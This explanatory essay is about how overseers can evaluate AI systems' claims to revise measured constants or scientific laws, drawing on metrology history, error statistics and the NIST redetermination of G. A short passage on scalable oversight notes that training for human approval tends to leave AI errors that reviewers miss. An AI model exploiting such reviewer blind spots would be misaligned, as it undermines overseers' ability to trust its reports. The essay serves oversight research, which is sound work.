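# Overseeing AI systems that propose revisions to measurement standards and scientific laws

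## What it takes to show that an accepted value or law is wrong

Science and engineering depend on shared numbers and rules, such as the kilogram and the second, the strength of gravity, the melting points in a handbook, and the equations in a textbook. Few people who use them have checked them. A revision claim is a claim that one of these accepted numbers or rules is wrong or has an exception. Scientists have long made such claims about each other's work. AI systems have now begun to make them too, and some of their claims have turned out to be right.

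If an AI system reports that an accepted value is off by two percent, somebody has to decide whether the AI system or the handbook is wrong. The proposer is the AI system that makes the claim, and the overseer is the person or system that must accept or reject it. AI systems make many errors, so an overseer who rejected every revision might be right most of the time, but would miss every real correction.

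### Four kinds of revision claim

The simplest revision claim is that a value printed in a table doesn't match the original measurement because someone miscopied a digit or converted a unit wrongly. An overseer who can find the original paper can often settle this in minutes.

Showing that a measured constant is wrong is harder. A physical constant is a quantity that physicists take to be the same everywhere, such as the gravitational constant G, which sets the strength of gravity. If the table's compilers copied the value correctly but the experiment was wrong, reading will not reveal the error, and somebody has to measure again.

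Unlike a measured value or a scientific law, a measurement standard is an agreed definition, so no experiment can show it to be false. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris. If the cylinder lost some metal, the kilogram became lighter. A proposer can only claim that another definition would be steadier or easier to use, and the change then needs the agreement of the people who maintain the standard.

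Finally, a law may be wrong, or right only within limits. According to schoolbooks, the time a pendulum takes to swing does not depend on how wide it swings. That rule is off by about 0.05 percent for swings of 5 degrees to either side, and by about 7 percent for swings of 60 degrees.

### Random and systematic error

Most revision claims start from two numbers that disagree, and what the disagreement means depends on whether the error behind it is random or systematic. Suppose a steel block has a true mass of 100.00 grams, and a laboratory weighs it on a balance that reads 0.30 grams too high. The individual readings also scatter by about 0.10 grams. The scatter is random error, which averaging reduces. In the mean of 100 readings, it falls to about 0.10/√100 = 0.01 grams. The 0.30 grams is systematic error, which averaging does not reduce because it shifts every reading by the same amount.

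Suppose a laboratory weighs a 100-gram mass on a balance that reads 0.3 grams too high. If it considers only the scatter of its readings, it will report 100.30 grams with a standard uncertainty (sigma, the stated size of the likely error) of 0.01 grams. That result is thirty sigma from the truth, and more readings will only make the laboratory more confident in it. A second laboratory with a sound balance gets 100.00 grams, also with an uncertainty of 0.01 grams. The two results differ by about 21 times their combined uncertainty, which is too much to be chance, but the gap doesn't show which balance is wrong. If the first laboratory had allowed 0.3 grams for a possible fault in its balance, the results would be about one sigma apart and would not conflict. The size of that allowance is a judgement, and physicists measuring the fundamental constants have often set it too low.

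The usual remedy is to measure the same thing by a different method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which biologists see the same pattern of dense bodies in cells through light, electron and acoustic microscopes. These instruments have different systematic errors, so it would be a very odd coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

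Random error alone can produce apparent conflicts when someone makes many comparisons. In the 1960s, particle physicists informally accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if it stood three sigma above the background, which happens by chance 0.27 percent of the time. They moved to four sigma (0.0064 percent) after someone pointed out how many graphs they were plotting each year. An AI system that compared 10,000 accepted values with fresh data would find about 27 three-sigma conflicts even if all the values and stated uncertainties were correct.

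### Duhem's problem

A conflict too large to be due to chance still does not show which assumption is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of this problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. To test a hypothesis H, a physicist also relies on other assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ about the instrument, the materials and the rest of physics. The prediction P follows from H and these assumptions together, so if P fails, we can conclude only that at least one of them is false.

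Duhem's main example is an experiment on polarised light by Otto Wiener. Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibration in a polarised ray runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who measured brightness by potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

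A later case shows what this means for an accepted law. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which a theorem of crystallography rules out for periodic crystals. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, recall that Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, and that he received a Nobel prize for it 29 years after the observation. The observation and the theorem were both correct. The mistake was to assume that an ordered solid has to be periodic, which hardly anyone had recognized as an assumption.

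Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the trouble from symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take the watch apart. An overseer checking an AI's proposal is partly in each position. The proposal adds possible sources of error, such as the AI's code and its choice of data, but the overseer can test these separately by rerunning the analysis with one step changed and seeing whether the conflict goes away. The assumptions about the physical world remain as hard to test separately as they were for Wiener.

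### The experimenters' regress

If the overseer asks for a new measurement, somebody has to show that the new instrument works, usually by testing it on something whose value everyone accepts. For instance, physicists would test a new spectrometer on the familiar spectral lines of hydrogen. This is a problem when the accepted value is itself in dispute. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress. Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives the right result, but they need a good instrument to find out what the right result is.

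His main case is Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, who announced in 1969 that a large aluminium bar had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that Einstein's general relativity predicts. Six other groups looked and found none. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter on the episode, notes that Weber criticised all six experiments and his own critics criticised five of them. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) maintains that the negative results alone did not defeat Weber's claim, and that certain scientists had to make a determined effort to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

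The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disputes this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The critics had swapped data and analysis programs, and had run Weber's preferred procedure on their own data and still seen nothing. They had also injected pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, whereas Weber's procedure missed such pulses. And Weber had admitted a programming error that created false coincidences between the two detectors. Collins replies that a pulse injected as an electrical jolt to one end of a bar may not resemble a wave passing through the whole bar.

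Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber, because a programming error is an error whatever gravitational waves are like. Collins is still right that the reliability of a calibration depends on how closely the test signal resembles the real one, which nobody knows for a truly new effect.

Because of the regress, people are also tempted to treat agreement with the accepted answer as proof of good work. Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped searching for systematic errors once their value matched their theoretical model. After many repetitions of the experiment, physicists settled on a different value. An overseer who examines only an AI system's surprising results will repeat this mistake and miss errors in the results that confirm accepted values or laws.

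### Scalable oversight, and why science is a hard test of it

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods by which a weaker overseer can judge the work of a more capable AI system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. One well-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report progress in limited settings but know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a method in production.

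Researchers commonly test these oversight methods on questions whose answers they already know, so that they can count how often the overseer is right. A real revision claim has no answer key. The closest substitute is the accepted answer, but an experimenter who graded by it would mark every correct revision as a mistake. Decisive evidence may also come very late. The first widely accepted detection of gravitational waves was in 2015, 46 years after Weber announced that he had detected them.

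Gravitational-wave physicists found a partial substitute for an answer key. Twice before 2015, a few insiders secretly put a fake signal into the detectors to see how the teams would handle it. Planted errors and planted corrections could test an overseer in the same way, but only with kinds of errors and corrections that the people planting them already understand.

### Ranking the checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks checks by how much trust they deserve. Its eight tiers are based on whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for the AI system to pass without being right.

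Formal proof is the strongest evidence. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof within seconds, and persuasive writing cannot get a false step past it. However, it does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Proof has a larger limitation for claims about nature. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms, and that even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. A proof can show that a law follows from accepted theory, but a correct new law will fail that check if the accepted theory is what needs revising.

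Executable tests come next. In a held-out test, the overseer runs the proposed law on data that the proposer did not use to find it. Passing is objective and hard to fake, but as Ding and colleagues note, a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism. The pendulum rule, for example, would pass a held-out test on any number of small swings. Mechanism recovery, which means finding the law that generated the data, therefore requires more evidence than good predictions.

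New physical measurement is in the third tier, together with simulation. It is slow. Bisht and colleagues estimate that trying to synthesise a new material can take months, and the result still needs interpretation before it counts as evidence. In fundamental physics, researchers now use machine learning for part of that interpretation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) warns that a classifier that has learned a quirk of the detector can introduce a systematic error that no one has modelled, and lead to a false discovery.

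Expert judgement is only in the sixth tier, below citation checks and learned scoring models, because a proposer can mislead a person. Experts have also been wrong in the past. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. They expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because developers train AI systems to win human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An expert can still help with little effort by asking which evidence would change the claim, which is one of the human checks proposed in *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do science.

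The AI system's own opinion is the weakest evidence, and a second AI system's opinion may add little to it. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses based on published papers, answers from different providers were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model (0.64 compared with 0.72 on their similarity scale for materials science). The experiment measured how similar the models' ideas were, not whether they made the same mistakes, but it is a reason not to treat two models as independent checks.

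The ranking needs one amendment for revision claims, because a strong check is useless if it does not test the claim. Only a measurement can show that the accepted value of G is wrong, whatever tier measurement belongs to. Ding and colleagues make the related point that a tier applies to a single statement, not to a whole system. A proposer's code may pass every test while its claim about what the result means is unchecked, and readers easily mistake the passed tests for support for that claim.

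### Proposals now outrun checking

All these checks take people's time, and Cornelio and colleagues argue that AI systems now generate hypotheses much faster than experts can verify them. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues note that laboratories had independently made 736 of them by the time of publication. In mathematics, where checking is easiest, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts at once in October 2026. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, use that release to illustrate "verification debt", the checking that remains undone when people start to build on a result. This debt would grow quickly after a constant was revised, because other values depend on it.

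Checking AI output also takes up some of the time that AI saves. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey of scientists who reported saving time with AI, 46 percent of whom spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, overseers could fail to evaluate claims well within their competence because they lack the time.

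Often the overseer lacks the materials for a check either. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent came with published code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that many reports of AI discovery are not scientific claims as they stand, because nobody could refute them. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether the discovery was already there. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Reports seldom count failed attempts and often omit the conversation between researcher and model, which hides how much the researcher contributed. Mossel wants any such claim to come with public access to the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model with its weights,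 and the full transcript.

Much of this objection concerns who made the discovery, which an overseer can often set aside. If an AI system reports that a table entry is wrong, the overseer can confirm or refute the report from the original paper, without the transcript. The training data matter more, because a model that has read an earlier paper making the same claim is not independent support for it. The failed attempts matter most. A three-sigma conflict is weaker evidence if the AI system tested 10,000 values than if it tested only one, yet Mossel's list of four does not include a count of failures. Bisht and colleagues would supply that count by having AI systems enter each hypothesis in a public register before they run any simulation or automated laboratory test of it.

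## Recommended constants: how often the stated uncertainty was too small

If experimenters understate their uncertainties, an ordinary mistake can produce a five-sigma conflict and be mistaken for a discovery. Physicists have measured the same few constants repeatedly for more than a century, and the later measurements show that many of the earlier uncertainties were much too small.

### How physicists arrive at a recommended value

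Most people who need a constant look it up in the tables of CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council. Its task group has issued a new set of recommended values, each with a standard uncertainty, every four years since 1998.

Few of these values come from a single direct measurement. Mohr and Taylor (2001), in *Adjusting the Values of the Fundamental Constants*, give the mass of the electron as an example. Nobody had compared an electron directly with a kilogram, so physicists calculated the mass from a formula:

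mₑ = 2hR / (α²c)

Here c is the speed of light. The Rydberg constant R comes mainly from laser measurements on hydrogen. The fine-structure constant α, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, comes from comparing the electron's measured magnetism with theory. The Planck constant h, the basic constant of quantum physics, came at that time from a balance that compared mechanical with electrical power. The uncertainty in h, 87 parts in a billion, was by far the largest of the four, so it accounted for most of the uncertainty in the electron's mass.

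There are usually several routes to each constant, and they never agree exactly. The task group writes an equation for every measured quantity in terms of a chosen set of constants, and then adjusts the constants until the equations reproduce the measurements as closely as possible. In its simplest form, the method of least squares looks for the constants that minimise this sum:

χ² = Σ (measured value − predicted value)² / (stated uncertainty)²

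A measurement with half the uncertainty of another gets four times the weight, so a laboratory that understates its uncertainty pulls the recommended value towards its own result. Because the equations relate the constants to one another, changing one measurement can alter many entries in the table.

The sum, χ², also tests the stated uncertainties. If they are right, it should be close to the number of input data minus the number of adjusted constants. For the 2022 set, Mohr, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, used 133 measurements and other input data to adjust 79 constants, so χ² should have been about 54. Their first fit gave 109.6, and a value that high would have a probability of only 0.001 percent if the uncertainties were right. Eight of the 133 data produced about 70 percent of the total. They multiplied the uncertainties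 of one large group of data by 1.7 and those of six other items by 2.5, which lowered χ² to 44.2, within the normal range. For the gravitational constant G, which they treat separately, the factor was 3.9.

The task group must use judgment to decide which uncertainties to enlarge and which data to leave out. It dropped the values of the proton's radius obtained from electron scattering because physicists disagree on how to analyse those experiments. It also replaced a 2011 measurement on rubidium atoms after the same laboratory repeated the experiment and found systematic errors it had missed. The new value was about 3 parts in a billion lower, although the laboratory had stated an uncertainty of 1.2 parts in a billion for the 2011 value. Recommended values also still change sharply. A 2020 measurement of the mass of the deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, was 4.8 sigma away from the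 value CODATA recommended in its 2018 set.

### Safe or precise uncertainties

*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) traces the choice between dropping discordant data and enlarging the uncertainties to cover them back to the first adjustment of the constants, which the American physicist Raymond Birge published in 1929. Birge had three good measurements of the speed of light, in kilometres per second: 299,796 ± 4 from Albert Michelson, 299,790 ± 10 from Rosa and Dorsey, and 299,700 ± 30 from Jean Mercier. (The ranges are "probable errors", which have an even chance of covering the true value.) Mercier's value clashed with the other two, and Birge left it out because he distrusted the theory behind it.

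He was right to choose Michelson's value over Mercier's. The modern speed of light, 299,792.458 kilometres per second, lies within Michelson's range and about three probable errors from Mercier's value. But dropping discordant data makes the remaining results agree and shrinks the calculated uncertainty, even if the adjuster drops the wrong data.

At a conference in 1970, the astrophysicist Peter Bender objected to this practice. When two results disagree, either may be wrong, or both may have uncertainties that are too small. Bender wanted the adjuster to assign a probability to each explanation and average over them. The stated uncertainty would then be larger, and later results would fall outside it less often.

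Barry Taylor, who had carried out an adjustment with two colleagues the year before, called enlarging the errors "an admission of defeat". He thought that few users needed the last decimal places, and that those who did were better served by values with small uncertainties. A wide uncertainty can hide a conflict that would have revealed an experimental mistake or new physics. Grégis describes the dispute as between safety and precision, and finds that CODATA has generally kept to Taylor's view. The enlarged uncertainties of 2022 look like a partial concession to Bender.

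The better policy depends on the user. Grégis points out that somebody testing an aircraft wing or drinking water needs a safe figure now and can't wait for physicists to correct their errors. For somebody judging revision claims, Taylor's policy is useful because it exposes conflicts. But under that policy, the sigma in the table describes the likely error only if nobody has overlooked anything, and a revision claim puts that condition in doubt.

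### The charge of the electron

The best-known case of an overlooked error is Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan watched charged drops of oil fall through air and then rise in an electric field. He calculated each drop's radius from its speed of fall, and the result is proportional to the square root of the viscosity of air, η. The electric force must overcome a drag proportional to η times the radius. The calculated charge therefore varies as η^(3/2), so a viscosity value that is 0.4 percent too low makes the charge 0.6 percent too low, however carefully the experimenter times the drops.

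In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913), Millikan wrote that his readings agreed so well that any appreciable error must lie in the constant factors of the formula. He had started to redetermine all of these about three years earlier, but still ended up with what the American Institute of Physics calls a plausible but wrong value for the viscosity of air. Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), put the resulting error in the charge at 0.6 percent, or three of Millikan's standard deviations, and it took 15 years to come to light.

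Physicists exposed it with measurements that did not involve air. They measured the wavelength of X-rays with a finely ruled grating, then used those X-rays to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal. They calculated the number of atoms in a mole from that spacing, the crystal's density and the atomic weights. The total charge of a mole of electrons was already known from electrolysis, and dividing it by this number gave the charge of a single electron.

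The values collected in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* show that the conflict took a few years to become clear. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's charge was about 1.592, and the present value, exact by definition, is 1.602177. Erik Bäcklin's 1929 X-ray value of 1.5988 ± 0.0048 was compatible with both. Joyce Bearden's 1931 value of 1.6031 ± 0.0010 was about three sigma from Millikan's, and by 1935 Bearden had 1.60230 ± 0.00017.

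Even then, it was unclear from the conflict whether the oil-drop or the X-ray values were wrong. New measurements of the viscosity of air settled the question. Gunnar Kellström published one in 1936, together with an oil-drop charge of 1.6071 ± 0.0037, which agrees with the X-ray values. Yet in the same year Bäcklin and Flemberg reported an oil-drop value of 1.5850 ± 0.0027. This is below the present value by more than six times its stated uncertainty, although the problem with the method was already well known.

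The error in the electron's charge also made other constants wrong. In 1929, Birge had six methods for finding the Planck constant, ranging from the spectra of atoms to the radiation of hot bodies. They agreed well, and he combined them into 6.547 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds with a probable error of 0.008. The present value is 6.626, about ten probable errors higher. Grégis notes that all six methods depended on the electron's charge. In the method based on the Rydberg constant, h varies as e^(5/3), so a charge 0.6 percent too low makes h about 1 percent too low, which is most of Birge's 1.2 percent error. The agreement between the six methods did not reveal the error because they shared an input. An overseer would have had to trace where each number came from to discover this.

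### A long record of overconfidence

In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961) thought such errors were normal. Youden, a statistician who advised the US National Bureau of Standards, wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had stated. Laboratories often estimated that error from the scatter of their own readings, which leaves out systematic error. He thought the calculated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory".

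Henrion and Fischhoff used a "surprise index", the share of cases in which the newer value differs from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation. If the uncertainties were well judged and the errors followed a normal curve, the index should be about 2 percent. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, and they called overconfidence the most common problem.

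Their longest example is the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. The US Climate Change Science Program notes in a draft report on uncertainty (CCSP, 2008) that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the one-sigma range of the recommended value did not include the modern value. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements settled on a speed about 17 kilometres per second too low. According to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*, a blog post about such histories, the dip led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing over time. Their proposed revision to a law of nature was wrong, even though it was based on several measurements that agreed with one another.

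In particle physics, six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well on the size of CP violation, a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Later, more accurate measurements lay about seven standard deviations from the earlier mean, and Henrion and Fischhoff knew of nothing in the experimental procedures that explained the discrepancy.

The Particle Data Group, which compiles the measured properties of particles, publishes plots of how its values have changed over the decades and takes a milder view of its own record. It attributes some large jumps to the addition of new data or the removal of old data, but mostly sees "a dull progression toward greater precision" close to the first values. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* quotes this verdict and disputes the word "dull". The post also concedes that the plotted error bars cover only one sigma, so many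 values should fall outside them even if everyone had estimated their errors correctly.

The largest count gives the Particle Data Group some support. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories, and added a smaller set of 320 measurements of seven physical constants. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

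z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If the uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal curve, z would exceed 5 in 0.00006 percent of pairs. It actually exceeded 5 in 2.4 percent of pairs in particle physics, 0.7 percent for long-lived particles, which are easier to study, and 7.8 percent for the physical constants. The stated uncertainties are evidently not more reliable when a constant is important, although the notoriously scattered values of G account for part of the 7.8 percent.

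The curves that fitted these data were close to a Cauchy curve. It has a central hump like the normal curve, but its tails shrink so slowly that 13 percent of results lie beyond five sigma and 6.3 percent beyond ten.

Differences beyond five sigma were most common, at 12 percent, in comparisons where many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer. These comparisons include much routine work, so they are not a fair match for the physical constants. But Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart. Physicists may stop looking for errors once they get the expected value, or they may be using the same methods. Either way, the published record probably makes the stated uncertainties look more reliable than they are.

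Bailey rejects several innocent explanations. Old and careless work is not the cause, because leaving out everything before 2000 hardly changes most of the results. Selective publication can't be the main cause either, because if errors followed a normal curve, journals would have to turn down millions of studies for each false five-sigma result they printed.

When physicists found the cause, it was often mundane. A 6.5-sigma shift in the fine-structure constant between two CODATA sets came from a mistake in a theoretical calculation. A Japanese measurement of the Avogadro constant was off by about nine sigma because the silicon was slightly uneven. Several radioactive half-lives measured at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology were wrong because a ring that held the samples in position had been slipping slowly for 35 years.

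Bailey's explanation is that researchers look for faults until their checks agree to within the stated uncertainty, and then stop. Some large errors pass these checks by luck, and more survive when there are fewer independent checks. The shape of the tails suggests that the effective number of checks is usually small. Six leading national laboratories, which regularly compare their physical standards and share methods, did much better, with roughly 0.1 percent of results beyond five sigma. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, their tails were about as heavy as anyone else's.

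### What a five-sigma conflict is worth

These frequencies change how an overseer should react to a conflict. Suppose that before seeing any new data, an overseer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an accepted value is wrong. Suppose also that if it is wrong, a disagreement of at least five sigma is certain to appear. Let p be the chance of such a disagreement when the accepted value is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the value is wrong, once the conflict has appeared, is

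0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × p)

Under a normal curve, p is 5.7 in 10 million, and the answer is 99.99 percent. Under a Cauchy curve, p is about 0.13, so the denominator becomes 0.01 + 0.129 and the answer is about 7 percent. The table repeats the calculation with the frequencies that Bailey observed.

| Source of p | Chance of a conflict above five sigma | Belief that the accepted value is wrong |
|---|---|---|
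| Normal curve | 0.00006% | 99.99% |
| Long-lived particles | 0.7% | 59% |
| Medical trials | 2.0% | 34% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 30% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 23% |
| Physical constants | 7.8% | 11% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 8% |
| Cauchy curve | 13% | 7% |

The middle rows are approximate because Bailey counted every disagreement, including those where the older value was wrong. The true p is therefore somewhat smaller than in the table, and the belief is somewhat higher, though still far below 99.99 percent.

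If an AI system reports a five-sigma conflict with a physical constant and calls an error in the accepted value practically certain, it has used the wrong error distribution. The report still deserves attention because it raises the probability of such an error from 1 percent to at least 7 percent. That justifies spending an afternoon checking the original papers and, for an important constant, perhaps making a new measurement.

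If measurement errors followed a normal curve, an AI system that compared 10,000 accepted values with new data should find no five-sigma conflicts by chance. At the rate Bailey found for physical constants, it would find about 780, most of them caused by underestimated uncertainties. No laboratory could follow up that many, so the AI system would have to rank them by a better measure than the number of sigmas.

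More data from the same method helps little. Under the Cauchy curve, a ten-sigma conflict raises the belief to only about 14 percent, compared with 7 percent for five sigma. A second five-sigma conflict in the same direction, from an independent method, raises it to 37 percent, and a third raises it to 82 percent. An AI system can therefore strengthen its case much more by measuring the constant with another method than by reducing the error of the first. It also has to show that the methods are independent, which Birge's six methods for the Planck constant were not.

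The starting figure of 1 percent is also doubtful. The accepted values come from the same laboratories and the same kinds of experiment as the measurements that Bailey counted, so they share the same record of underestimated errors. If an accepted value rests on a single old experiment, and an equally careful new one disagrees with it, there is no reason to favour the old one. With a starting figure of 10 percent, a five-sigma conflict under the Cauchy curve raises the belief to 46 percent instead of 7 percent. Before deciding how sceptical to be of the AI system, an overseer should find out how many independent measurements support the accepted value.

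## The gravitational constant and other replications that disagreed

The recommended value of the gravitational constant G rests on 16 measurements that disagree with one another. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2025), in *Activities of Working Group 13*, put the spread at about 100 parts per million (ppm), although the best experiments have stated uncertainties of 12 ppm. They could not trace the disagreement to any one method of measurement. Stephan Schlamminger, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), spent ten years repeating another laboratory's experiment on that laboratory's own apparatus, which nobody had done with G at this precision.

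The apparatus came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, which had used it to measure G twice. All values of G here are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists BIPM's results as 6.67559 ± 0.00027 in 2001 and 6.67554 ± 0.00016 after most of the equipment had been rebuilt. The two agree to 7 ppm, but both are more than 200 ppm above the value CODATA recommended in 2014. Either BIPM was right and most other laboratories were wrong, or its two experiments shared an error. According to NIST, BIPM's scientists and other specialists agreed that a different team should repeat the work in a different laboratory. The apparatus reached NIST in 2016.

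### Two methods on one balance

Four metal cylinders stand on a carousel. Inside it, four smaller cylinders sit on a disk that hangs in a vacuum from a metal strip about as thick as a hair. When the carousel turns, the outer cylinders pull the inner ones sideways and the strip twists. The gravitational torque, or turning force, is

N = G × Γ

where Γ depends only on the masses and their positions. The team calculates Γ, measures N, and divides to get G.

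There are two ways to measure N. In the first, the team lets the strip twist and measures the angle θ:

N = κθ, where κ = 4π²I / T²

The stiffness κ of the strip comes from the time T of one free swing and the moment of inertia I, which the team calculates from the shape and mass of the hanging parts. In the second method, the team applies a voltage V to electrodes beside the inner cylinders until the electric torque cancels the gravitational one and the strip stays still. In simplified form,

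N = ½ V² × dC/dθ

where dC/dθ is the change in the electrodes' capacitance with angle.

Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2022) argued in the conference abstract *Determination of the Gravitational Constant Using a BIPM Balance* that the combined result is robust because the two methods have very different systematic errors. For example, if the instrument reads every angle 50 ppm too large, the twist method gives a G that is 50 ppm too high. The voltage method divides by the angle, so its G is 50 ppm too low, and the error cancels in the average.

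Both methods divide by the same Γ, so an error in Γ shifts both results by the same proportion. Siegel (2026) notes in *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* that a one-micron error in a distance would shift G by more than a dozen ppm. The agreement between BIPM's two methods was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, for the same reason as the agreement between Birge's six values of the Planck constant.

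NIST kept the design but replaced some parts. Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* lists a new disk with parallel faces, new control software, and a second set of masses made of sapphire. The team measured G with copper masses first and then with sapphire, in case the material affected the result.

### The envelope

Schlamminger knew BIPM's answer and worried about drifting towards it. In Lea's *One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics*, Schlamminger calls this danger "intellectual phase locking", in which an experimenter compares each result with the expected one and unconsciously stops looking for errors when they match.

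The remedy was blinding, or hiding the final number from the analysts until they have finalized the analysis. According to NIST's news release, a colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a number from the measured weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Because Γ contains the masses, the false weights shifted every calculated G by an amount that only Abbott knew. The team could still check whether its results agreed with one another, but could not compare them with BIPM's.

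Schlamminger planned to open the envelope in 2022 but called it off at the last minute because he realised he had overlooked an effect related to air pressure. A vacuum chamber always holds a little gas. In The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, Schlamminger explains that this gas, together with a tiny temperature difference, produces a false torque that nobody had described before. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026), a reanalysis of the published data, cites NIST's estimate that the false torque is about 1.4 piconewton metres. The gravitational torque with copper masses is about 31,200 piconewton metres, so the false torque is about 45 ppm of that.

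Because of the blinding, Schlamminger didn't know whether a correction for the gas would move the result toward BIPM's or away from it, so a wish for agreement can't have influenced the decision to delay.

He finally opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, during a talk at a conference in Colorado. The secret number had to be large and negative for NIST's value of G to match BIPM's. It was, and he felt relieved, but later that day he realised that it was too large, which put NIST's value well below BIPM's.

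### How large the disagreement is

The team analysed its data for almost two more years and published in *Metrologia* in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the published value as 6.67387 ± 0.00038, an uncertainty of 57 ppm. BIPM's 6.67554 is 0.00167 higher. The combined uncertainty is √(0.00038² + 0.00016²) = 0.00041, so the two results are about four sigma apart.

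The relative gap is 250 ppm. NIST's release gives 235 ppm, probably because it uses BIPM's original 2013 value, 6.67545, which BIPM later corrected. NIST's website also gives a different value for G itself, 6.67366 ± 0.00020, in the abstract on the publication record for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026). The abstract is probably from an earlier draft, because its author list omits Antonio Possolo, an author of the published paper. An AI system that compared the two pages could easily report the difference as an error in the published value.

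The draft's figures would also have put NIST and BIPM about seven sigma apart instead of four, mostly because the stated uncertainty was smaller. Rothleitner and Schlamminger had reported a preliminary uncertainty of 24.1 ppm after the unblinding, less than half the final 57 ppm. The team explains, in a passage Siegel quotes, that it added a "dark uncertainty" to cover the scatter among its own data sets.

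The scatter is easy to see in the four values that Kumar takes from the *Metrologia* paper:

| Masses | Method | G | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Voltage | 6.673642 | 23 ppm |
| Copper | Twist | 6.674021 | 30 ppm |
| Sapphire | Voltage | 6.672637 | 38 ppm |
| Sapphire | Twist | 6.673636 | 94 ppm |

With the voltage method, sapphire gives a G 150 ppm lower than copper does, although NIST's release calls the copper and sapphire results "virtually identical". The difference is more than three times the combined uncertainty, so the larger final uncertainty was justified.

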